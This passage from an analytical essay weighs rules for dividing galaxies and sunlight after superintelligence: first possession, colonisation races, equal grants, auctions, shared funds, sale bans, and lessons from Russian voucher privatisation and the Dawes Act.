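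Equal division does not necessarily create this problem. Heller's shops stayed empty because several parties could veto the use of each one. There are enough galaxies to give each living person two whole ones, which they could use without anyone else's permission. Holdouts would be a more serious problem in the solar system, where many people would have to share one Sun, and one shareholder in Mercury might refuse to let anyone dismantle it.

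First possession also does not reliably produce medium-sized holdings. The US Homestead Act of 1862 did produce them, but it limited each settler to 160 acres and required five years of residence. Without a similar limit, one group with a head start could claim billions of galaxies under the rule Goldstein and Salib are willing to accept.

### Whether trade corrects the first distribution

Goldstein and Salib use industrial history to answer the worry about head starts. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the most valuable use of them. Owners of a resource have no monopoly on ideas for using it, and if they hoard it for a better price, the high price encourages others to invent a substitute. Governments can also break up companies that become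 too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

The oil example is weaker than it looks. Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880, but its share had fallen below 70 per cent by its break-up in 1911, partly because competitors drilled new fields in Texas and elsewhere. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, competitors will have no comparable new source of resources.

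Usable energy also has no substitute, because every machine and computation needs some. Inventions can help people get more from a given supply, but they don't directly help someone who has none. An owner would lose little by hoarding, because stars give off only a tiny part of their mass as light while the owner waits, and the rest would still be there to use. The owner of a galaxy could wait a billion years and still find buyers, whereas an oil company that waits too long risks being left with a product nobody needs.

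Even efficient trade does not even out wealth. A landowner who sells an estate for its full price is as rich as before. Goldstein and Salib accept that when bargaining becomes nearly free, allocation becomes largely a question of who starts with what. They would correct unequal wealth through taxes and transfers. That is reasonable where a democratic government can tax the owners, but it relies on collective power over them, which first possession does not create.

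Trade might also stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that owners with linear preferences who don't mind waiting would have nothing to exchange, because each wants as much as possible and can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. The first division would then be permanent. Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computation, and both could gain from exchanging what they learned.

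As an example of such trade, suppose one owner has 99 galaxies and another has one, and both have linear preferences. If the smaller owner invents a technique that gets 1 per cent more value from every galaxy, the larger would pay up to about one galaxy for it. The smaller owner's holding could double, to 2 per cent of the total. A technique that raised yields tenfold would be worth up to 89 galaxies, so a single invention could give the smaller owner most of the galaxies. But nobody would pay that much for something they could work out for themselves. If both sides have superintelligent AI with access to the same physics, they will probably make most of the same discoveries. The price would then be low, and the first distribution would largely persist.

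### Racing for unclaimed stars

First possession also has a drawback before a galaxy has an owner. Until somebody arrives, the galaxy is open to all, like Hardin's pasture, and whoever gets there first can claim it.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where this could lead. In the model, colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a title to an oasis that is still empty, so the first seed to land keeps it. The number of successful new colonies per old colony is

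G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources that the colony has available for launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. To keep the example simple, suppose that every surviving seed finds an empty oasis. A colony that can afford 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives, founds ten new colonies.

Ten new colonies are more than a colony needs to keep its line going. Some of its descendants will launch sooner, when they have the resources for only 100 seeds, and found just one new colony each. They do not multiply, but they move ahead of relatives that waited. Others might use the surplus for faster seeds or longer flights. As long as colonies at the front have any surplus, a colony that puts its surplus into speed can overtake them. The only stable front is therefore one where G equals 1, meaning that on average one of the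 seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony, however much the colony grows. The rest of the growth goes into staying ahead.

The same logic determines how much colonists would pay for tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the loss rate per light year raises survival to one in a million. A colony at the front would pay up to a million times as much for the tougher seed.

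In the model, this outcome can arise even if nobody wants it, because colonists who prefer to stay and build something lasting fall behind, and others take the stars ahead of them. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Likewise, the colonists use up resources that support rapid growth and leave behind those that take too long to exploit. Hanson does not estimate what fraction of the total they destroy.

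Racers who plan ahead can also waste a prize, even without selection over generations. Suppose two equal groups compete for a galaxy worth 100, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend 10, each expects to be left with 40 on average. A group that raises its spending to 20 wins two times in three and expects to be left with about 47, so both have reason to spend more. They stop at 25 each, when they have spent half the galaxy's value between them. With ten equal groups, the loss rises to 90 per cent. The economist Gordon Tullock used this kind of model in 1980 to explain wasteful lobbying.

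Both models assume that racers can keep gaining an advantage by committing more resources. The speed of light limits how much they can gain from faster probes. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99 per cent, but is less than 1 per cent faster. That difference could still decide who arrives first, but the total energy used may be modest compared with the prize. Even if competition made the six-hour launch use a thousand times more energy, it would take 250 days of sunlight, and the Sun has about 5 billion years left. Racers could instead compete by sending many more probes or arming them, which has no such natural limit.

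Hanson's selection effect also depends on many generations of short flights. Sandberg's *Space races* contrasts this with the long-range launches in *Eternity in six hours*, which use limited resources and involve only a few generations, leaving little time for the fastest colonists to displace the others. Sandberg adds that those launches were not designed for speed, so competition might still change how people carried them out. Hanson's model also assumes fixed technology and omits both slower colonists with different preferences and coordination between colonies. It is good evidence that a race could be wasteful under certain conditions, but weak evidence that an actual race would consume most of the universe.

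*Space races* finds that if two groups are unequal and can see each other's capabilities, the one with more resources can claim everything first. The weaker group then has no reason to race, which avoids much of the waste in the final launch but gives all the galaxies to one owner. Because both groups would know this in advance, they would compete earlier to become the larger one, perhaps by seizing the solar system's resources or rushing the development of AI. First possession therefore tends to waste resources when groups are equal and to concentrate ownership when they are not. Goldstein and Salib's defence does not address the waste caused by the race itself.

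In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They could limit the speed or number of probes. They could also charge George's rent in full, which would leave the winner of a race with only the return on its own equipment and little reason to overspend on arriving first. Both methods need an authority that can reach the settlers. It would be simpler to assign title before anyone launches. A treaty could still give out whole galaxies as private property, with the incentives that Goldstein and Salib want owners to have, but its drafters would have to decide who receives each galaxy.

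## Handing out shares: equal grants, existing wealth, auctions and joint funds

A treaty that assigns galaxies before launch needs a list of recipients and a rule for what each gets. The simplest proposals give everyone alive the same amount. Others allocate galaxies according to existing wealth or by auction, and some give people shares in a joint enterprise instead of a piece of space.

### The same amount for everyone

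If 8 billion people shared the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each would get 2.5. If they shared only the Milky Way, each would get about 12 of its 100 billion stars. An equal share of the Sun's output would be about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is also about 2,500 times the power humanity uses now, assuming current use is about 20 trillion watts rather than Ord's figure of 12 trillion.

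Galaxies vary so much in brightness that the treaty office would have to sort them into bundles with the same total starlight. Some people might get a single large galaxy and others dozens of small ones. On Ord's figures, each bundle would shine about an eighth as brightly as the Milky Way. The office could then assign the bundles by lot. Even so, Mara might draw a galaxy that her probes can reach in a few million years, while her neighbour draws one that takes billions of years to reach and from which her settlers can never send a message back. The neighbour loses a lot if she hoped to hear from them, but very little if she only wants as many happy lives as possible to exist somewhere.

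The census also has to count people rather than countries. James Bennett, a director of the Foresight Institute, used radio bands to warn about this in a seminar summarised in the institute's *Space Development Property Rights & Legal Considerations*. International negotiators gave each country a slot, so small countries got large amounts of bandwidth that they could sell. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received the same number of galaxies, Tuvalu would have about 10,000 for every inhabitant and India would have one for every 14 people. Equal shares per country could still easily find support, because states would negotiate the treaty.

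### Renting out shares of the Sun

Few people could use 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 essay, describes how they could earn an income from it instead. Each of 9 billion people owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's output and may collect that much for free. Anyone who collects more has to rent the difference. Owners list a price in a central register, and the state matches the collector with the cheapest available share, sends the collector a bill and passes the payment on to the owner. In the essay's example, the bill is $283, due within 30 days. At that price, a company that collected 1 per cent of the Sun's output would need 90 million shares and owe their owners about $25 billion.

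The rent would probably be much lower at first. While 99 shares in 100 are idle, owners who want any income have to undercut one another, which drives the price towards zero. The price would rise only once companies wanted to use nearly all the light, much as Henry George's rent rises once settlers have taken the good sites. This partly answers the essay's concern that charging for sunlight too early would slow an industry that benefits everyone. Early rent would cost companies little, although they would still have to deal with the register.

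Solar panels are hard to hide, so inspectors could check the scheme more easily than a land tax, which requires estimating what a site would be worth without its buildings. But a share measured in watts doesn't account for position. A collector in a close orbit casts a shadow on those farther out, and the economist David Friedman, speaking at the same seminar, listed places with a clear view of the Sun among the few things in space that are already scarce. The essay proposes heavy fees for blocking the light of an inhabited planet. It also considers whether owners should be free to choose their tenants. If they were, a solar company could refuse to hire anyone who didn't rent it their share at a discount. Matching owners and tenants anonymously would prevent this.

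### Existing wealth

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars people would receive if stars were shared out in proportion to wealth. It divides 2 × 10²¹ stars by the world's total wealth in 2022, about $450 trillion, which gives 4.4 million stars per dollar. The table converts the results into galaxies of 100 billion stars.

| Net worth | Share of people | Share of wealth | Average galaxies per person |
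|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 0.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 6 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 79 |

If shares were proportional to existing wealth, a person would need about $56,000 to get as much as under an equal grant, and most people have less. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would get around 5 million galaxies each, while children without savings and graduates whose loans exceed their assets would get nothing. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine anyone being left unsatisfied, because even the poorest group would get about 3 billion stars per person. If settlers never left the Milky Way, however, one star would cost $4,500, and six people from the poorest group would have to share one.

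Hardly anyone argues that this division would be fair, but it could happen anyway if rich people traded their assets on Earth for claims in space or refused to support a treaty that ignored their wealth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* concedes that a first portion might have to reflect existing wealth for political reasons. One of its commenters notes that people usually defend inequality as a reward for work and talent or as necessary for markets to function, and expects neither defence to hold after superintelligence.

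The rule also affects how people behave beforehand. If they expect to keep permanently whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. According to the same essay, the AI Futures Project recognises a version of this danger in the space governance supplement to its scenario. People who expect a division by bargaining power would spend the years before it competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. An equal grant removes most of that incentive, because getting richer would not increase anyone's share.

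### What a galaxy might cost

An auction lets people decide how much of their wealth to spend on space. In early 2026, Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, guessed that an average galaxy would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

The upper figure is the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. It assumes that people would value all the galaxies together as highly as everything else they own. If only the $260 trillion of investable assets counted, the price would be $13,000. Both prices are fractions of world wealth, so they would rise as the economy grew. By the time of the auction, the economy and the dollar price might both be a million times larger. Someone who had put aside $25,000 in 2026 could still afford a galaxy if the money had grown as fast as everyone else's. A person with the average wealth of about $60,000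 could buy about two and a half galaxies, the same number as in an equal division.

Kwa's reason for the lower figure is political. If the galaxies sold for less than 1 per cent of world assets, or $250 per galaxy, whoever was in power a thousand years later would call the auction clearly unfair and reverse the sales or shoot down the buyers' probes. Within these limits, the price depends on what people want. Some would value a galaxy 10 billion light years away about as much as a near one, while others, such as people who want a traditional life on Earth, would pay almost nothing for either.

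The lower limit is the less secure of the two. Bidders who expected a later government to cancel the sale would offer less, which would make the sale look even more unfair, and nothing in the auction keeps the price above $250. The seller would have to set a minimum price. Reversing the sale would also be difficult. A probe that left straight after the auction at 80 per cent of light speed would be 800 light years away after a thousand years, and a pursuer at 99 per cent would need another 4,200 years to catch it. Kwa suggested using small laser-powered probes for this, but did not know whether they would work. Buyers would therefore have reason to launch quickly, before a government could cancel the sale.

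Prices would also vary widely around the average. The average galaxy is a twentieth as bright as the Milky Way, so at the upper price per unit of starlight, a galaxy like ours would cost $500,000. If buyers cared about exchanging ideas with the rest of civilisation, they would compete for the galaxies that allow it, and outer galaxies would become cheaper.

According to Kwa, the main threat to the estimate is that most people may be unable to invest in assets that grow at the average rate. If world wealth doubles every year for ten years while a saver's fund grows by 50 per cent a year, the saver ends up with 58 times as much money but can buy only about a twentieth of the galaxy that the same savings would have bought at the start. If the wealth of the very rich or of AIs outgrows everyone else's in this way, few people will own even one galaxy.

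Several commenters doubted that people who are wealthy today could keep their share. One argued that passive investments don't last over long periods, because the managers gradually become the real owners or revolutionaries take everything. Another pointed out that capital earns a return now because it is needed for production, but owners of old factories would have little to bargain with if a tiny self-contained factory could build almost anything from raw matter. Someone replied that people who controlled more matter and energy in the solar system would also have more military power, so their holdings would still count for something. Even if that is true, it gives ordinary savers little reason to feel secure.

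### Private titles and common revenue

If everyone owns the galaxies before an auction, everyone also owns the proceeds, even though the winning bidders become the galaxies' exclusive owners. At Kwa's upper price, the auction would raise $500 trillion in today's terms, or $62,500 for each living person. At the lower price, each person would get $625.

Alaska already combines private and common ownership in this way. Oil companies own the oil they pump under state leases, and the state puts at least a quarter of its royalties into a fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to residents, including children, whether or not they have anything to do with oil.

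People without savings can bid for galaxies only if they get their money before the auction. Someone given $62,500 beforehand could bid for two and a half average galaxies, but if the money came afterwards, they could no longer buy anything from the treaty office. In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described an auction in which shipwrecked people each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on their island, until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. With equal credits for galaxies, Mara could spend everything on one nearby spiral, while her neighbour, who doesn't mind distance, might get ten far-off galaxies for the same price. This solves the problem that made a lottery unattractive, as long as the office doesn't also accept ordinary money.

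Once bidders can use their own money, existing wealth again affects who gets the resources. Some people welcome this because they think ordinary owners would leave their stars idle and the highest bidder would probably make the best use of them. The argument works when bidders have similar means. But a billionaire with a mild interest in a galaxy can outbid a thousand people who want it far more, so a winning bid is not good evidence of who would use the galaxy better.

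### What AI 2040 proposes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lists its Space Governance Plan under "Speculative Analysis". According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the plan combines auctions with a broad initial distribution of claims, which people may then sell. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* estimated each person's claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies.

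The epilogue also mentions reserving 10 per cent of resources, or 2 billion galaxies, for people who behaved altruistically. If one person in a hundred qualified, each would receive 25 galaxies, about ten times an equal share. The essay on permanent inequality argues that the prize is unlikely to improve anyone's behaviour, because people who fear permanent poverty will accumulate what they can instead of being good and hoping for a reward. It also argues that people would tailor their behaviour to whatever test of altruism the judges used. To prevent this, the judges could count only good deeds done before the prize was announced, but then the prize would no longer encourage anybody.

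Before any of this happens in the scenario, production on Earth is private, and the United States auctions tradable permits to build robots and computing hardware. The government then pays Americans a "citizen's dividend" out of income from the use of AI and robots, according to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Adjusted for falling prices, the dividend is $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. It rises so fast because the government ties it to the production of computing power.

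Such a dividend would give people without other wealth something to bid with, but only if they lived in a country that paid it. In the scenario, other countries also get a share of AI-generated wealth in return for following the rules. If their citizens received much less than Americans, they would also end up with fewer galaxies in an open auction.

One of the scenario's authors said in the comments that AIs should probably work out most of these questions, and that the team described particular solutions to make the possibilities concrete. Forethought likewise leaves open what combination of democracy, markets and AI advice should determine how space is used. The proposal is therefore better evidence of which rules people might accept than of which rules a superintelligence would recommend.

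### Shares in a joint enterprise

A nine-billionth of the Sun is far more than a person could sensibly consume but too little to make Mars habitable. A commenter on *Splitting the Sun Equally* therefore suggested that people pledge their shares directly to projects, such as a colony at Alpha Centauri or habitats the size of continents. A project that needed a thousandth of the Sun's output would need 9 million pledges. It would not need a business plan, because its supporters would provide energy without expecting rent. The commenter admits that this gives up many advantages of a market. For example, without prices, a project has little reason to release energy that others need more. Plots on Mars would be harder to pledge than sunlight because they are not interchangeable, so projects would need a market for exchanging them.

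People who prefer an income could instead own part of a fund that holds shares in many companies. Norway's oil fund, which citizens own through the state, holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and the companies remain privately owned. The fund manager would have to watch for dilution: when a company issues new shares, each old share becomes a smaller part of the company. If the number of shares grows by 2 per cent a year, a fixed holding loses half its percentage in 35 years and falls to one 400-millionth of its original percentage in a thousand years. New shares usually bring in new capital, so the holder need not become poorer. But a fund meant to entitle people to a fixed fraction of space permanently would have to receive new shares too.

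*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, would sell shares to people and governments around the world. The government of the country where the companies are based would regulate them and promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes.

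The model separates profit from votes. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but class A shares carry one vote, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A shares. The other classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If a company had 90 million A shares, 9.9 million B shares and 100,000 C shares, the C shareholders would receive 0.1 per cent of the profit and cast 35 per cent of the votes, while the A shareholders would receive 90 per cent of the profit and cast 31 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profit and votes to be widely spread, but the structure allows a company to distribute profit widely while a small group holds most of the votes.

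Bostrom compares this private model with nationalisation by the United States, using the Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World stock ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would have a coefficient of 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. Taxes on profits, and competition if there are several companies, would spread the gains from the private model more widely.

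The ranking depends on the measure, though. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger portion of its company shares. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project, no 1 per cent of humanity would own more than about 24 per cent of it. Nationalisation would therefore give less to the largest owners than open investment would, although it includes fewer people, at least if the project stays under democratic control, which Bostrom doubts. An equal grant to everyone alive would do better on both measures. Bostrom responds that the people who now hold power and money might never agree to more inclusive schemes, whereas company law already exists and powerful investors would have a personal interest in defending it.

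Even very unequal holdings might make everyone rich. Bostrom imagines a slightly generous person with 1,000 galaxies who gives away one of them, or 0.1 per cent. That galaxy would provide about 10 solar systems for each person alive. Bostrom adds that people may become less generous after such a change, that other civilisations may have claims on the same stars, and that many people care about having more than others. The gift would also do little for someone with linear preferences, since an equal grant would give them 250 billion average stars instead of 10.

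Shares in a company or fund work better for the solar system than for distant galaxies, because a shareholder on Earth can receive dividends from a solar collector near Mercury. If a galaxy is too far away to send anything back, its joint owners would have to agree on what their settlers should do there.

### Newborns, copies and AIs

All these rules treat newcomers differently from the people present at the start:

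| Rule | People born later | Copies of a person | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equal grant | Depend on gifts and inheritance | Divide the original's grant | Get a grant only if the census includes them |
| Equal dividend with a regular census | Join when they are born | Each adds a claim, unless the rules prevent it | Get a dividend if the census includes them |
| Existing wealth | Depend on gifts and inheritance | Divide the original's wealth | Get stars if the law lets them own wealth |
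| Auction | Have to buy from earlier winners | Gain nothing from their number alone | Can bid if they may own money |
| Company shares | Can buy or inherit shares | Gain nothing from their number alone | Can invest if the law allows it |

Equal shares based on a single census soon become unequal through inheritance, though the heirs have done nothing to deserve the difference. Every couple in one family line might have one child, and every couple in another might have four, with each child marrying someone from a family of the same kind. After three generations, each descendant in the first line has inherited eight original shares, or 20 galaxies, and each in the second has inherited an eighth of a share, or about a third of a galaxy.

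Recounting people at regular intervals would give newborns a share, but it would also reward anyone who could increase the size of their own group. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a digital person who buys a lot of computing power, runs a million copies, profits from the extra shares and then archives all but one of the copies. In a population of 9 billion, everyone else's share would shrink by only about one part in 9,000, so few would notice. If many people did this, it would become a race to make copies. Bennett expected biological versions of the problem, through strategic breeding and migration, and concluded that the headcount for a first dividend would have to be instantaneous.

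*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests treating all clones of a person as a single recipient. People would then gain no extra shares by copying themselves, and the rule seems fair when the copies are first made. But if someone made a million copies, after a century each might have its own friends and plans and still hold only a millionth of an ordinary share. A rule could let copies qualify as separate people after a long enough time, which would slow the race to make copies but not end it. Children pose a similar problem if parents can secretly raise them to serve the parents' aims. The essay treats such forced alignment as a possible violation of the universal rights in the AI 2040 scenario.

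When Alaska had to decide how much newcomers should receive, its legislature first wanted to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court rejected the plan in 1982 because it divided citizens into classes by length of residence. Alaska has paid equal dividends since then, with a waiting period for new arrivals. A waiting period works for migrants because moving is costly and each person can live in only one place. It would be a weaker barrier to digital people, who could start a million copies that all wait out the period together.

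AIs make the choice of whom to count even more important. If an equal grant included 80 billion AIs as well as 8 billion people, each recipient would get about a quarter of a galaxy, and humans would hold 9 per cent of the total. If it left the AIs out, beings that might be able to suffer and make plans would own nothing because of how they came into existence. An auction avoids the question of which AIs to count, but it is open to any AI that can earn money. AIs could do so under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, and they might earn far more than people. Bostrom proposes open investment mainly for the period before full superintelligence, because a later world could contain digital minds with an enormous range of abilities and moral claims. Giving each mind one share might then make little sense.

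## Selling shares and delaying their allocation

An equal grant guarantees equal ownership only on the first day. If people may sell their galaxies, ownership a century later would depend largely on who had money to buy them, and many of the biggest buyers would be people who were already rich when AI arrived.

### How wealth concentrates once machines do the work

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because rich people save more of their income and earn better returns. Many economists think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when owners accumulate machines faster than the workforce grows, each machine earns less and wages rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel accept this account of the past but expect AI to end the pattern. If robots can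 operate other robots, extra machines stay useful however many there are. Owners of capital, who have usually received 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries, would then receive nearly all of it.

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, do not think this alone makes inequality grow forever. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level, which they suggest is a Gini coefficient for income of about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep rising if large holders saved a larger fraction of their income or earned higher returns. They probably would earn higher returns, because many fast-growing companies are private and take money only from large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8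 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

A small difference in returns is enough to concentrate wealth over time. If the rich and everyone else each start with half of the world's wealth and reinvest all their income, and the rich earn 12 per cent a year while the others earn 10, the rich will own 86 per cent after a century. After three centuries they will own more than 99 per cent.

People who spend their savings today can usually earn more by working. Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated economy, a family that spent its capital could almost never recover. Someone who sold a galaxy and spent the money would likewise have no wages to buy it back.

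People can make more robots but not more galaxies. Once every galaxy has an owner, rich investors can increase their share only by getting galaxies from other people. If they cannot do so by force, the rules on sales determine whether inequality on Earth carries over into space. Goldstein and Salib expect trade to disperse large initial holdings, but that requires large owners to sell to small ones.

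### A tax on capital, and doubts about the premises

Trammell and Patel would tax capital at rates that rise with wealth, and in all countries at once, because otherwise owners would invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, the investor can put all new money into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade if the return is 5 per cent a year, and within a year if it is 100 per cent. Investors might also move equipment into international waters or outer space, where no country could easily tax it.

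They would tax large inheritances in particular, and they consider requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. They also consider limiting the fraction that people with little wealth can spend, because those people might otherwise use up assets that they and their heirs will always need. They admit that taxing capital would slow growth, because growth in such an economy comes from reinvested income.

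The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) shows that this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or a return on capital that stays attractive to savers forever. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because new AI makes last year's equipment obsolete and investors want compensation for the loss. Capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there. As long as wages matter, taxing capital would also hurt workers, because they would have less equipment to work with. If Albrecht is right, people who sold a galaxy would have some chance of earning enough to buy another, though the chance would probably be small if capital income had pushed up the price.

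Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds the premises implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will invest sensibly even though AI outmatches them, and that property rights will hold at any scale. If AIs are allowed to own capital, Mowshowitz expects the ones that pursue the highest returns to end up with nearly everything. Freely tradable galaxies would then go more to AIs than to billionaires, which gives people who want humans to keep something a further reason to restrict sales. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests, more hopefully, that benevolent superintelligences might level out human inequality, either immediately or after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two.

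Mowshowitz also objects to parts of the tax plan. An inheritance tax would raise little if nobody died, and a spending requirement might lead owners to destroy matter and energy just to comply.

### Whether a larger share buys a longer life

The July 2026 essay on permanent inequality applies this worry to space. Its author ranks the AI 2040 scenario among the best 5 per cent of realistic futures but rejects one feature of it. People may trade their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, so those who are wealthy when AI arrives can end up controlling most of space permanently. According to the author, the scenario's epilogue accepts this because even the poorest people would be rich by 2026 standards. Because the AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction, the author worries that politicians will come to accept a permanent underclass and forget the condition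 that everyone be rich.

The critic's main argument relies on the link between energy and years of life. The critic argues that the owner of one galaxy would live only a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how people happened to divide wealth in one decade. Mowshowitz sees no injustice in such a gap. He thinks people could be very happy with a thousand times their present wealth and an end to ageing, even if someone else owned Andromeda.

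The argument is weak for a person who wants to live on as a single human-sized mind. On Ord's figures, an average galaxy emits about 2 × 10³⁶ watts of light. A digital mind that ran on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, could live for 10³⁵ years on one year of that light, if it could store the energy. Nobody knows whether protons decay, but experiments suggest that they last at least about 10³⁴ years on average. If their average lifetime is not much longer than that, the mind's hardware would fall apart before it had used much more than one year's light, and another 999 galaxies would not extend its life. Extra galaxies would matter much more to someone who wanted to become a far larger mind or support a huge number of descendants.

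### Shares that nobody may sell

The critic's first remedy is to make shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, pledge them or lease them for long periods. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits, and many countries ban organ sales. By the critic's account, AI 2040's space supplement suggests only a waiting period before people may sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

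A ban blocks trades that would benefit both sides. Mara might have drawn a faint galaxy nearby while her neighbour drew a bright one far away, and each might prefer the other's. A public office could allow people to swap galaxies but still forbid sales for money. It would have to compare the galaxies' values, though, or people could disguise a sale by swapping unequal galaxies and secretly paying the difference.

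Owners could also keep the title to their galaxy and sell its starlight and matter. The critic suggests that people with no other use for their galaxy could mine it and send the output home. Selling current starlight does little harm, because unused light escapes anyway. But an owner who sold matter year after year could end up with the title to an empty galaxy. A ban would therefore need to limit how fast owners may use up their matter, much like Trammell and Patel's maximum rate of spending.

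Mara could also take a buyer's money and let the buyer write her probe's instructions, an evasion that is harder to stop. Whoever programs the first probe to reach a distant galaxy largely determines what happens there. If courts refuse to enforce sales, a buyer who pays in advance usually risks getting nothing, but this buyer would not need a court after launch because the probe would already be following the buyer's instructions. Inspectors would have to check before launch that each probe followed its owner's wishes, and Mara could still claim that the buyer's wishes were her own.

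UmamiCuboid, the reader who objected to giving religious settlers a galaxy, doubts that a ban is necessary. If everyone received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, so much wealth would come onto the market at once that all the money on Earth might persuade only a small minority to sell.

Whether that is true depends on how poor the sellers are. Suppose that buyers spend a tenth of the world's $500 trillion of assets and that half of humanity sells. Each seller gets $12,500 for two and a half galaxies, which is a low price but more than four years' income for someone who lives on $8 a day. If everyone already received an AI dividend like the one AI 2040 describes for Americans, far fewer people would need the money.

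Even if only one person in five sold, a thousand buyers could get 4 million galaxies each. Families that kept their shares at first could also sell them much later. If 5 per cent of the remaining families sold every century and nobody bought shares back, 60 per cent would still have their shares after 1,000 years, but only 0.6 per cent after 10,000.

### What happened to Russia's vouchers

The critic's main cautionary example is Russia, which in 1992 began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. The critic says most people sold their shares cheaply and a few owners took control within a decade. Research on the programme supports much of this account, but it also shows that the freedom to sell shares was only part of the reason control became so concentrated.

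About 144 million Russians collected a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could sell it at once, exchange it for shares at an auction or hand it to an investment fund. But the auctions usually offered only about 29 per cent of a company. In around three quarters of companies, the managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51 per cent at a low official price. By the time the programme ended in 1994, insiders held roughly two thirds of the average privatised company, before outside buyers could have accumulated many shares.

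Share prices were extremely low. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on or helped run the programme, report in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at under $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen. Many people needed cash because consumer prices had risen roughly 26-fold in 1992. Outsiders also had good reason to pay little for a minority stake in a company whose managers could ignore them. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova argue in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) that managers and controlling owners then looted many companies, for instance by selling the output cheaply to firms they owned themselves. Small shareholders could therefore lose nearly all the value of their shares even if they never sold any.

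The most notorious transfers were made through loans rather than vouchers. In late 1995 the government borrowed from banks and put up its stakes in a dozen companies, including large oil producers, as security. It did not repay the loans, and insiders won the stakes in auctions they had helped to organise. Daniel Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) finds that even these deals covered only a small part of the economy, and that Soviet-era managers gained more from privatisation than the bankers did. Ownership still became concentrated. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky's *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) finds that 22 business groups accounted for about 40 per cent of 2003 sales in the industries it covers.

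People could not sell their vouchers in Czechoslovakia's programme, but investment funds still collected about 70 per cent of the voucher points in the first round, often by promising large payouts. Some fund managers later stripped the assets. A sale ban therefore does little if people can hand control to an agent who then works for someone else.

Mara's galaxy is safer than a Russian voucher because she would own all of it and no manager could dilute her stake. The Russian experience applies more directly to shares in a joint company that collects sunlight. It is also a reason not to let people sell while they are poor and have no idea what their share is worth.

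### Waiting periods and inherited shares

A waiting period addresses that last problem only while it lasts. The US Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots that Native American owners could not sell for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials end the restriction early for any owner they judged competent. By 1934 owners had lost about 27 million acres of these plots, many of which they sold under pressure or to pay taxes.

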